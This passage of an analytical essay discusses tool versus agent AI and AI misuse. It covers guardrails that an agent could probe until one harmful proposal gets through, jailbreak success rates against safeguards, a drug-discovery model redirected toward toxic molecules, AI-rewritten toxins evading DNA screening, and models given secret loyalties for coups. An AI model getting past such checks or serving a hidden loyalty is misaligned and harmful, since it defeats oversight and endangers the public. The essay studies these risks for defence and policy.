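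best result in *A* ≥ best result in *T*.

The inequality is correct, but it doesn't show that a useful tool is impossible, or even that the agent's advantage is large. Branwen acknowledges that the two sides could be equal, and that the agent must have learned when not to act. Someone who owns a car and a bicycle can make any journey at least as fast as someone who owns only a bicycle, but people still find bicycles useful. The same reasoning shows that the most harmful agent is at least as harmful as the most harmful tool.

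### The loop that makes an agent

Turning a language model into an agent takes very little code. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) describes the process formally. In outline, the scaffold does this:

```
context = [the user's task]
repeat:
    action = model(context)
    if action is "finished": stop
    result = run(action)
    add action and result to context
```

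Suppose the task is to repair a program that crashes. The model's first answer might be a command that runs the program. The scaffold executes the command and adds the error message to the model's context. The model then proposes a change to one file, and the scaffold makes it. The cycle repeats until the program works or the model stops proposing changes. In each round, the model only answers a question about what to do next. The loop gives it a record of what has happened so far and a way to affect the computer.

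A developer can turn this agent back into a tool by adding one line before `run(action)` that waits for a person's approval, but anyone who controls the scaffold can delete that line.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* defines an agent as unsafe on a task if it ever asks to run a program from a forbidden set. No method can determine this in advance for every agent. Suppose an agent starts a calculation and requests a forbidden program only when the calculation ends. Knowing whether this agent is safe requires knowing whether the calculation ever ends, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine that for all programs. But a scaffold can block every program in the forbidden set, and engineers can prove that it will. Deciding what belongs in the set is harder, since an agent can do damage with ordinary programs such as email.

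### Reasons to expect restraint

Karnofsky had already responded to a version of the economic argument in 2012, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Some people had told him that developers racing other teams for power would build agents. He replied that such developers would be ignoring the conventional wisdom that it is dangerous to let a computer act in the world without being very sure it will be helpful. He argued that people that reckless would not slow down to apply a theory of safe goals either, so the right response would be security measures to stop them from launching unsafe agents.

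This was a good reply to the Singularity Institute, which wanted to develop such a theory. It is less effective against Branwen, whose argument doesn't depend on anyone being reckless or wanting power. A company might drop its reviewer after carefully calculating that the review costs more than it saves. Security measures can stop a few rogue developers, but they are poorly suited to preventing a choice that most ordinary businesses would make.

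In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned whether very capable AI needs to be a single agent. Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, pictured a growing collection of services, each performing a bounded task with limited time and resources. One service might translate documents, another might design circuits, and others might check their work. A translation service needs broad knowledge of the world to translate well, but it doesn't need any goal beyond translating the document it is given.

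The collection of services as a whole would then have general ability. When people needed something new, they could ask a service that develops other services. AI could also speed up AI research this way, because research consists of tasks that separate services could perform. Drexler allowed for agents as one kind of product among many, but not as the source of progress.

This answers part of Branwen's economic argument, because a customer who wants a result can buy it from a chain of services without handing everything to one open-ended agent. But if a person passes the work between services, they cause the same delay as the reviewer. If a program does it, the chain may behave much like an agent, although its parts are easier to inspect and each has a limited job.

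Aguirre thinks people would lose little by relying on tool-like AI. He adds in *Keep The Future Human* that people have barely begun to use existing systems. If governments limited the computing power behind the largest models, he expects companies would invest in making smaller ones better and more specialised.

Aguirre also argues that it is better to wait. If some great benefit does require AGI, people can still have it once they know how to build AGI safely, but a mistake made in a hurry might be permanent. The argument is strong if the danger is as large as he believes, though delayed cures would come too late for some people.

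Aguirre's argument is compatible with Branwen's, because tools could provide most of the benefits even if each company has a reason to switch to agents before its rivals do. Because of that incentive, Aguirre relies on laws to prevent companies from building the most dangerous systems, rather than expecting the market to choose tools by itself.

### Who predicted better?

Karnofsky partly changed his mind about the importance of the difference between tools and agents. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) explained that he had once thought this difference was a likely reason why so few AI experts worried about losing control. After getting to know the field, he found that most researchers simply hadn't engaged with the subject. In a longer personal document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he added that when Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared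 in 2014, he saw no AI researcher criticise it with an argument like his own, which made him doubt that the distinction was so important.

Karnofsky also had technical reasons for thinking the tool approach was more likely to prove infeasible than he had thought, though he didn't rule it out. Reinforcement learning was then advancing quickly, and it seemed to make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. Together with deep learning, it also made programs harder to understand than he had expected.

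The first widely used language models looked more like Karnofsky's original prediction. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could discuss almost any subject but only wrote replies. A 2023 LessWrong discussion, *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, asked who had been right. The person who started it credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing the boom in such systems, but judged that Branwen's prediction was proving the better one because developers were racing to turn the same models into agents.

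One commenter thought that these agents would at least be easier to direct than people had feared. In an old thought experiment, an AI told to fill a cauldron floods the room, because adding more water makes the AI slightly more certain that the cauldron is full. A robot controlled by a language model would probably just fill the cauldron, since it would understand what the person meant. Another participant replied that a model that learns from human writing can also learn to deceive, and may do so without being asked.

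Developments since 2023 support Branwen's prediction that companies would build agents. By 2026, programmers routinely used agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. His claim about intelligence has held up less well. Language models acquired their broad knowledge by predicting a fixed collection of text, without choosing what to read or testing anything. Reinforcement learning then made them much better at long reasoning, as he would have expected, but people can still use the resulting models as tools. Much of the new mathematics that AI produced in 2026 came from people asking a model questions.

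### Agents at work

The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent can complete a freelancer's whole project to a professional standard. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from real commissions in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. It contains 240 projects, representing over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000, or about 25 hours and $580 each, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The agent receives the client's instructions and files, and human judges compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The score is the share of projects in which the AI's version is at least as good.

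When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. By July 2026 the best score was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its new model Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, about twice the score of the next-best model in the same table.

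Better scaffolds helped raise the July scores. The agents could use more than 30 professional programs and had up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first revised it until the critic accepted it or the money ran out. This setup partly resembles Drexler's services, since each job had a fixed budget and an end, but one general model did every kind of work, unlike most of the services he imagined.

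The economics can also change quickly. In July, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to $150 per project for the leading model. At a success rate of 15.8%, a client who spent the full amount every time would pay about $950 for each acceptable project, more than the professional's $580. At 41.3%, the cost would be about $360. These figures are rough because they leave out the cost of checking which projects are acceptable.

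Checking an AI's work can take considerable time. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom that was supposed to show its 3D model. It had made the picture with an image generator, and the model itself was crude and malformed. A client who looked only at the picture would have missed this. The Center for AI Safety also tried an AI judge, but it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted only 6.3%. Someone who knows the software still has to open the files, and by Amdahl's law, the time this takes limits how much AI can speed up the whole project.

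Brand and Burnham (2026) caution in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and self-contained, so even a very high score would not mean that AI could take over a whole profession. The index also measures what agents can do, not how people choose to use them. A client who commissions a floor plan from an agent gives up control over the steps of the drawing but still decides whether to build the house. Reviewing only the finished product takes much less time than approving each step, and it may be enough when the agent works on files in an isolated computer, but not when the steps themselves have effects, such as sending emails or moving money.

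### Building the agent from an honest predictor

Even Bengio, whose Scientist AI is meant to have no goals, now plans to build an agent from it. In an interview recorded in April 2026 with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, he explained that the world is demanding agents and companies are building them. Wiblin says in his introduction that this demand had been the biggest practical objection to the Scientist AI.

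In the basic method, a program uses the Predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. It then chooses an action that is likely to achieve both. This is close to the planner Karnofsky sketched, except that the program carries out the action instead of reporting it.

The search for good actions can weaken the guardrail, however. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful proposal in a thousand. A single harmful proposal will almost certainly fail. But if an agent tries a thousand different ones, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

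1 − 0.999<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 63%.

An agent that learns from the guardrail's past decisions could do better than chance at getting past it. Bengio accepts that an agent trained separately to get past an imperfect guardrail will always find a way.

Bengio proposes using one network for both jobs and training it on them together. The network would estimate how likely an action is to succeed, how likely it is to cause harm, and how reliable its own answers are. Training would keep the agent from favouring actions for which the guardrail's estimates are uncertain, and the system would reject questions it could not answer reliably. Bengio believes the mathematics behind the Predictor can be extended to show that such an agent is extremely unlikely to pursue a difficult and harmful goal of its own.

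The proof that Bengio and colleagues published in July 2026 covers only the Predictor. Extending the Predictor into an agent is harder to justify than the Predictor itself. The argument that the Predictor is safe depends on never rewarding it for the effects of its answers, but an agent has to choose its actions for their effects.

Money is another obstacle. Bengio thinks the guardrail could be fairly cheap, because it only has to predict harm, but that the agent would need about as much computing power as the leading models. According to Wiblin, LawZero had raised about $35 million, whereas a model on that scale would cost billions. Bengio hopes companies or governments will pay for it. He blames competition for the risks companies now take, since a company that held back would fall behind. If he could offer them a safe agent that was equally capable, competition would give them a reason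 to adopt it.

### Rules that keep a person in charge

Some laws already require a person to make certain decisions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them, with exceptions, such as when they explicitly consent. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires two qualified people to separately verify a match made by a system that identifies people from a distance, for example by their faces, before anyone acts on it. There are some exceptions for police and border control. In California, health insurers may use AI to help review claims, but since 2025 only a licensed clinician may refuse a treatment as medically unnecessary.

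These laws keep AI a tool for one kind of decision, but they don't stop a company from selling the same model as an agent for other work. They also can't ensure that the person making the decision thinks carefully. A clinician with hundreds of cases a day may approve whatever the AI recommends.

Company policies are easier to change. The leading developers all sell agents, so none of them limits its general models to use as tools. Some of their products do ask for permission. Claude Code, for example, normally asks before running a command that could change something. But users can turn these requests off, and having to answer them all day gives people a good reason to.

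## What can a malicious user do with a controllable AI?

Keeping a person in charge of an AI protects others only if that person means well. Someone using an AI to commit fraud will approve every step, and an AI that follows instructions better is more useful to them.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) develops this objection in detail. The paper is about AGI agents, but the main step of the argument also applies to tools. An AI that often ignores or misinterprets its instructions is of little use for any long plan, good or bad. Methods that make it reliable remove that obstacle for everyone who can give it instructions.

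Suppose a fraud works only if a model carries out ten instructions correctly. If the model gets each instruction right 80% of the time and its failures are independent, the fraud works with probability 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11%. At 99% per instruction, the probability is about 90%. Developers work hard to make models more reliable because an honest business with a ten-step job gets the same improvement.

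The objection depends on how AI systems are trained in practice, as well as on definitions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe an aligned AI as one whose goals match those of some group of people. Those outside the group are exposed, because the AI gives their interests no weight. This problem wouldn't arise if the group included everyone whose interests matter, but a developer or a thief can often reuse the original training methods to point the system at narrower aims. They conclude that aligning AI conflicts with preventing its misuse, at least for several widely used methods, but that the conflict isn't inevitable.

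Removing an AI's goals does not protect against malicious users, and it removes any goal of preventing harm that might have led the AI to resist their orders. LawZero's proof about its Predictor does not cover deliberate misuse. As Branwen notes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Bostrom warned in 2014 that people could misuse even a safely confined oracle.

### A drug-discovery program in 2021

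The best-known demonstration of misuse involved a narrow tool. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, which uses AI to look for medicines, was invited to a conference and had to prepare a talk on how others might misuse its technology, according to Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022). Its scientists Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins decided to try misusing it themselves, and published the result in 2022 with Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Cédric Invernizzi of a Swiss government laboratory.

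The company had a program that proposes new molecules, using models that predict how each would behave in the body. The researchers explain, in a passage quoted in *Using Artificial Intelligence Drug Discovery to Design Chemical Weapons*, that the program normally rewards a predicted effect on the disease and penalises predicted toxicity. They made it reward toxicity instead, and in under six hours it produced 40,000 candidates (a figure repeated in *Six Hours, 40,000 Compounds, and Two Recent Publications on Dual Use*, Suuberg 2022). The models predicted that some of these would be at least as toxic as the nerve agent VX.

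The program did what its operators asked both before and after the change. It did not malfunction, had no aims of its own, and took no action outside the computer. A version that followed instructions more reliably would have given the operators a better list.

It is less clear how dangerous the list was. The experiment was computational, and predictions of toxicity can be wrong. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) objected that the world already has more than enough chemical warfare agents without AI inventing others. This seems right, since would-be poisoners seldom lack toxic molecules to choose from and have much more trouble making one and using it without being caught or killed. But new molecules could help someone avoid the lists that customs officers and chemical suppliers check, and governments took the result seriously. The team briefed the White House science office,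 according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

### Protein design and DNA orders

By 2023, attention had moved to proteins. Software can now design a protein for a given purpose, but the design is only a sequence of letters. To make the protein, a laboratory usually orders the DNA for it from a specialist company. Most large suppliers first screen the order with software that looks for similarity to known toxins and pathogens.

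Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wondered whether AI could rewrite a known toxin so that DNA-screening software no longer recognised it. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this to paraphrasing a sentence, which changes the words but keeps the meaning. Horvitz and the protein engineer Bruce Wittmann tested this on a computer in late 2023, and the rewritten versions passed the screening at two leading DNA suppliers.

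The researchers told only the suppliers and a few biosecurity experts about the result while a larger team worked on a fix. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team used open-source design software to generate about 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins and ran them through the screening tools. The tools caught nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the variants. Suppliers around the world received a patch after ten months of work. The patched tools missed about 3% of the variants, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*.

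Nobody made any of these proteins, so it is unclear how many would have worked. Researchers later tested harmless proteins in the laboratory and found evidence that the design software may not yet be able to change a protein enough to escape the patched tools while keeping it functional.

Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, then tested whether the patched tools could recognise short pieces of the redesigned genes. They cut the DNA for 5,505 redesigned proteins into about 700,000 fragments and submitted them to four tools. A 2024 US government framework asked suppliers to screen fragments of 200 nucleotides (the letters of DNA) or more, and recommended lowering that threshold to 50 by October 2026. Two of the tools reliably recognised fragments of 50 nucleotides without further changes. Of the others, one missed too many fragments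 and one raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better.

False alarms matter because real attempts are rare. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, one of the suppliers, told Science News that "close to zero" people have tried to order malicious proteins. Suppose a supplier handles a million orders, one of them malicious, and its software wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Its staff would have to look through about 10,000 harmless orders to find the dangerous one, and they might well approve it by mistake.

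The patch may not last, because it still works by comparing sequences, and better design software will produce working proteins that resemble nothing on the list. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2026) presents free screening software that could keep most people from getting the most dangerous material for many years, but predicts that protein design will gradually undermine it. *Beyond sequence similarity* (2026) proposes screening for what a protein would do, starting with toxins because they are the easiest case. According to Wittmann and colleagues, no supplier can use such a system yet.

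### How much does AI help an attacker?

A design program needs a user who understands biology, but the worry with language models is that they might supply that understanding. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists at troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. This didn't show whether a beginner could use such a model to do the laboratory work, as one of the scientists who later tested that question explains in a METR post (2026).

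Active Site, a research group, ran the test as a randomised trial in the summer of 2025. It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus. Half could use the internet, and the rest could also use the leading AI models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group completed the core tasks, or about four and five people respectively.

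So few participants finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that the group with AI did better at 16 of 17 smaller steps, although this advantage was not statistically significant either. The models tested are also now more than a year old. The trial is good evidence that models' high scores on biology questions overstated how much a beginner could do with their help in the summer of 2025, but it is weak evidence about what a beginner could do with today's models.

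AI seems to give novices more help with work they can do at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues compared novices with and without AI on several sets of such tasks, and those with AI did better. Anthropic found in 2025 that a model without its usual safeguards gave substantial help with planning tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon. Several companies added safeguards to new models that year because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such a weapon.

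Experts may be more important to study than beginners. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI will help experts sooner and that the ability it adds to experts matters more for the worst outcomes. An expert already has the practical skills that the novices in the trial lacked, and may need help with only one or two hard problems. But there are far fewer experts than beginners, and most have careers to lose.

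Computer crime provides more direct evidence, because attackers already use AI and need no laboratory. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group had used its models to automate 80 to 90% of the work of breaking into other organisations' systems, while people made only a few critical decisions. Criminals also sell ready-made AI tools to buyers who could not have written them. It is harder to say whether AI has increased the total damage, because reported attacks have risen but companies have also become better at detecting them.

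### Ordinary customers

Most people who misuse a model will get access the way everyone else does, by opening an account. The developer still holds the model, so it can train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter requests and answers, and close accounts. Customers can try to get around these safeguards by rewording a request or splitting it into harmless-looking questions.

They often succeed. In tests summarised by the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) in its second update, sophisticated attackers got past a model's safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of working, that chance would be 1 − 0.5<sup>1/10</sup>, or about 7%. The number of attempts then makes a large difference:

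| Attempts | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7% |
| 3 | 19% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 50 | 97% |

Attackers learn from their failures, so their later attempts are probably more dangerous. Imperfect safeguards give much more protection if the company closes an account after noticing three suspicious requests than if it lets people keep trying. An attacker can open new accounts, but this is harder if the company checks who its customers are.

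Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model. This gives customers some of the developer's power to change what the model does, including what it refuses to do.

### Theft and open weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the company's filters and retrain it to stop refusing requests, and the company can't cut off their access. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung say that such a thief can use the same methods as the model's designers to control it.

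As of December 2025, there was no publicly confirmed theft of a leading model's weights. Thieves have a strong motive, since these models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. AI data centres may be unable to keep out the most capable government hackers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that the CIA, the NSA, Google and Microsoft have all suffered serious breaches despite spending heavily on security. A thief would also need expensive computers to run a large model, so a government or a rich criminal group is more likely than a lone attacker to steal one.

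If a model's weights are open, anyone can download it instead of stealing it and then remove its safeguards. The developer cannot recall the copies or fix flaws in them that it discovers later. Filtering the training data only slows a determined attacker. Aguirre concludes in *Keep The Future Human* that governments will have to restrict which models developers may release, much as they restrict details of nuclear and explosive technology.

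Such restrictions would sacrifice many benefits of open models. Researchers use these models to find flaws, hospitals can run them without sending patients' records to another company, and speakers of small languages can adapt them to their needs. Open models also make people less dependent on a few large firms, though Aguirre doubts that they do much to reduce those firms' power.

A common compromise is to judge each release by its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to what people could already do with other models and the internet. This is sensible for a single decision, but small additions compound. If each of ten releases raised the number of people able to carry out some attack by 10%, each could pass the test, but the final number would be about 2.6 times as high.

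The best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones in late 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. So when a company puts safeguards on a dangerous new ability, it may be only months before others can get a similar ability without them. That delay can still be valuable because defenders need time to fix weaknesses, and the patch for DNA screening took ten months.

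### Vetting people and guarding bottlenecks

A company can offer its AI's most dangerous abilities only to people it has checked. Google DeepMind limits its protein designer AlphaProteo to selected researchers, and some developers give their strongest computer security tools only to approved organisations. Wittmann's team also restricted the sensitive data from its study, and anyone who wants it must apply to IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation in Geneva.

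Vetting works best when few people have a legitimate need for a tool, but thousands of biologists and security engineers would have to apply for the most useful ones. A student in a country without a well-known university might struggle to qualify. Vetted people can also be dangerous. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory.

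Another approach is to guard a physical step that the attacker can't avoid, instead of restricting information. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* (2026) points out that protein design software is harmless until somebody makes the protein. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* adds that a DNA order shows the supplier what someone wants and who they are. Checking orders works whether the design came from a closed model, an open one or a textbook, and it doesn't require anyone to make an AI refuse.

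Screening DNA synthesis orders works only if every supplier does it, because an attacker needs just one that doesn't check. Britain, the US, New Zealand and the EU have all proposed or introduced guidance or laws on screening, according to *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* (2026). IFP, an American think tank, counts fewer than 50 people in the world who work full-time on securing DNA synthesis, even though this work could prevent a pandemic.

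Fraud, propaganda and hacking have no equivalent bottleneck. People mostly have to rely on defending against them, and AI can help with that too. For example, a program that finds software flaws is as useful to the people who maintain the software as to those who attack it. In a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software.

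Defenders can search for flaws first, with full access to the code, and a flaw they repair is gone for everyone who installs the repair. But they have to find and fix nearly every serious flaw, while an attacker needs only one, and many hospitals and small businesses take months to install updates. Defenders are worse off in biology. Designing a vaccine with AI may take days, but testing it and giving it to billions of people takes far longer than a virus needs to spread.

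### Hasn't this always been true of technology?

Horvitz says in Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* that almost all major scientific advances can do harm as well as good. People misuse cars, chemistry textbooks and telephones, but nobody thinks cars should be harder to steer because of it. On this view, misuse is a problem for the police and the courts, and it is no reason to avoid building controllable AI.

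The comparison works well for a route planner, reasonably well for a program that proposes molecules, and less well for a general system that can do most of what a skilled team does. Aguirre explains that a rich person with bad intentions could already try to hire a team of chemists to make a weapon, but would have to find the chemists and persuade them to do something plainly criminal. Some would refuse, and one might call the police. Aguirre worries about AI that gives a very wide range of people "high capability plus high loyalty".

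Societies have relied on people's reluctance to help with crimes more than they usually notice. Large crimes need many helpers, any of whom might refuse or report the plan. An obedient AI replaces these helpers and removes that risk. Ordinary tools such as cars have no conscience either, but they have not replaced human accomplices.

### Obedient to whom?

The natural answer is to give the AI some of that reluctance. Developers already do this when they train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung explain. These aims conflict, because a harmless model must sometimes withhold a true and helpful answer, which gives its user less control over it.

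A model's developer has more control over it than its users do. The developer decides which requests the model refuses and can change that decision with further training. If a chemist asks about a pesticide and the model refuses, the chemist has run into a limit the developer chose. Refusals shift control from the user to the developer, and anyone who steals the model's weights gains the developer's control.

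Developers could go further and build a model that refuses them too. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that a superhuman agent with a firm goal of resisting misuse would mostly succeed. But a model that resists retraining by a thief must either tell the thief from its developer or resist both. If it resists both, nobody can correct its mistakes about what is harmful. Corrigibility, which researchers want as protection against an AI with bad goals, makes misuse easier because a system that accepts correction will also accept a new purpose from whoever is able to correct it.

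| What the model does | Who could misuse it | Who could correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys every user | Any user | Its maker |
| Refuses harmful orders from users, but accepts retraining | Its maker, a thief, and users who get past the refusals | Its maker |
| Refuses harmful orders and resists retraining | Few people, if it judges harm well | Nobody, even if it judges harm badly |

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a related choice between static and dynamic alignment. A statically aligned system has goals that match people's current wishes and then stay fixed, while a dynamically aligned system updates its goals as their wishes change. Dynamic alignment is better for ordinary users, who often change their minds, but it also lets a criminal adjust a long plan as it unfolds. With a static system, the criminal may lose control partway through the plan, but ordinary users face the same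 risk.

Most developers have chosen the option in the middle row of the table. It seems the best of the three while nobody can confirm that a model judges harm well, because people can still correct mistakes. The drawback is that the model's safety depends on how well its maker guards the weights and on whether the maker itself behaves well, which is a separate problem.

Other measures avoid much of this conflict. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung single out research on robustness, which makes a model behave consistently even when someone tries to trick it. This helps a model stick to its refusals without making it better at following a criminal's orders. They also favour rules such as outside risk assessments and checks on customers' identities, since these can reduce misuse without making an AI harder to correct. Screening DNA orders has the same advantage.

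### When does narrowness help?

A narrow AI is safe from misuse only if knowledge of its subject can't be used to hurt people. Nobody can hurt anyone with what KataGo learned about Go, even by retraining it. The molecule generator was nearly as narrow, but some molecules are poisonous, and a model that is good at avoiding them must have learned what makes a molecule poisonous.

A malicious user can do less damage with one narrow tool than with a general agent. A program that designs proteins can't rent a laboratory, plan the release of a biological weapon or write emails that trick a supplier. The user needs other skills, or other people, for those steps. A general agent can help with all of them, so limiting a system to one domain removes much of what makes general AI attractive to an attacker.

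However, a narrow tool is usually worse at refusing harmful requests. A language model can often detect from a conversation that someone wants to poison a neighbour, but a protein-design model receives only a technical specification, with no information about who wrote it or why. Narrow models also tend to be smaller, which makes them easier to copy and retrain, and their developers have often given little thought to misuse. Of 375 biological AI tools that researchers surveyed, only 3% had any safeguards.

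The risk also depends on whether the AI acts or only advises. An AI that only answers questions leaves the criminal to do the work, which the trial with novices suggests can be a serious obstacle. This protects people much better against weapons that must be made in a laboratory than against fraud, where the AI's answer may be the finished scam email. An agent can also send the email, read the reply and repeat the process with ten thousand other people.

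The need for expertise used to keep most people from misusing specialised design software. That protection is weakening because developers now connect these narrow tools to language models, which let beginners operate them with requests in plain English. Unlike the tool, the language model can understand a request, so it can refuse a harmful one unless the user has downloaded both and removed the model's refusal behaviour.

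## What if those who control the AI abuse it?

A government or company that lawfully runs an AI can decide what the AI refuses, without having to steal it or trick it into cooperating. Leaders of that government or company could use the AI to seize power illegally.

An obedient AI can replace a criminal's accomplices. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research group Forethought, argues that it could also replace the soldiers, officials and workers a dictator depends on to follow orders, carry out policies and keep the economy running. Until now, a dictator could fail if enough of these people refused to cooperate.

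### Why copies are different from people

Suppose an unlawful order succeeds only if all *n* people needed to carry it out agree, and each has a 90% chance of agreeing. If they decide independently, the chance that they all agree is 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>. Now suppose copies of one AI model do these jobs instead, and there is a 90% chance that its training leads it to obey such orders. Because the copies are identical, they will mostly obey or refuse together.

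| Number needed | Chance that all the people agree | Chance that all the copies obey |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 90% |

Large plots succeed more often than these figures suggest, because people don't decide independently. Soldiers watch one another, and many join whichever side seems to be winning. But a plotter who needs fewer people still has fewer chances to fail. The similarity between copies can also protect the public, since a model that reliably refuses unlawful orders will refuse them in every office at once. Whether a model does so depends largely on the few people who decide how to train it.

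Human officials also hold back because they could face punishment. *Law-Following AI*, a law review article by O’Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), gives the example of a prisoner who insults a guard. In response, the warden secretly stops the prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. Under US civil rights law, the prisoner could sue the warden for damages. If an AI ran the prison and did the same, he couldn't sue it, because the law applies only to persons. The state is also immune in this example, so he gets no compensation.

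### Systems loyal to a leader

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three routes to a coup. In the most direct, a leader replaces people with AI systems that obey only the leader. They worry most about armed forces, where drones and robots could replace soldiers. Loyal systems in the civil service could also help a leader find and prosecute opponents, and a general strike would achieve less if AI could do the strikers' work.

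*Law-Following AI* includes a fictional case set in 2032. A US president who is losing an election sends a secret order through an AI adviser to a team of AI hackers. The hackers take over a rival's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. A human team would have had a legal duty to disobey, and any member could have exposed the plan.

Narrow tools can greatly reduce the number of people a leader needs, although replacing a whole army or ministry would take general agents, or at least a great many specialised ones. In 1989, East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time employees in a country of 16 million. Much of their work was listening, reading and filing. Today, separate programs can transcribe phone calls, recognise faces and rank people by how likely they are to join a protest.

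These programs are tools, because an officer still decides whom to arrest and the police still have to make the arrest. The leader still needs some people, but in the table, cutting their number from 50 to 10 raises the chance of success from 0.5% to 35%. Limiting AI to narrow tools would therefore make this kind of coup harder, but not prevent it.

### Hidden loyalties

If an AI is secretly loyal to a leader, people don't get the warning they would have had if the leader had demanded that loyalty openly. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* defines a secret loyalty as a case in which someone intentionally causes a model to advance a particular actor's interests without telling the people who use or inspect it. A related position paper, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, points out that public criticism and competition can discourage loyalties that a developer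 admits to, but not those it hides.

Davidson and colleagues think the heads of AI companies pose the greatest risk of abuse. A chief executive could tell the AI systems that do the company's research to make the next model loyal to the chief executive, and that model would then build the same loyalty into its successor. If AI did all the research, no human employee would need to know. Years later, an army might buy a system that descends from these models.

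Companies are moving towards that situation. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The company's automated monitors flag one or two in every thousand records of AI activity, or about 100,000 a week. People review about 50 of those, which is roughly one in every one to two million of all records. Senior staff still make the major decisions, such as whether to release a model, so a secret programme would have to include them or escape their notice.

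A mild case of undisclosed favouritism came to light in July 2025, when users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's opinions before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model having information about who made it. The incident shows that a widely used model can favour one person's views without its users being told, though it doesn't show that anyone planned to give the model a loyalty.

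An AI can have a hidden loyalty without being an agent. A chatbot that only answers questions could describe one candidate slightly more favourably to a hundred million voters. A narrow program that identifies military targets could consistently overlook one side's vehicles. Taking over an army from within would require systems that can act, and that are probably general enough to recognise a good opportunity. LawZero's Scientist AI is also vulnerable, because its safety proof assumes that nobody has chosen the training data to make honest predictions harmful.

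### Exclusive access

The remaining route is for a few executives or politicians to keep the strongest AI for themselves and use it for planning, hacking, persuasion or weapons design, which requires no loyal officials or hidden flaw. They could defend this as a security measure. Pistillo and colleagues say the AI systems that companies use internally are already more capable than those they sell. They also report that AI capabilities double about every four months, so a group with a year's lead would be three doublings ahead.

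Several companies are now close competitors, and the best open models are less than a year behind. Any one group would find it hard to gain a decisive lead unless its AI greatly accelerated its own research, a possibility that worries Davidson and colleagues.

Exclusive access to an AI can be dangerous even if the AI has no goals and never acts. Suppose a general could ask an extremely accurate predictor, "If I order this brigade to surround parliament, will its commander obey?" By asking about every commander, the general would learn whom to replace before the coup began. A guardrail would block these questions only if whoever configured it had listed helping a coup as a harm. Hacking many military systems at once, however, would require AI agents or a large team of human experts, who might refuse.

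### Is this a greater danger than losing control?

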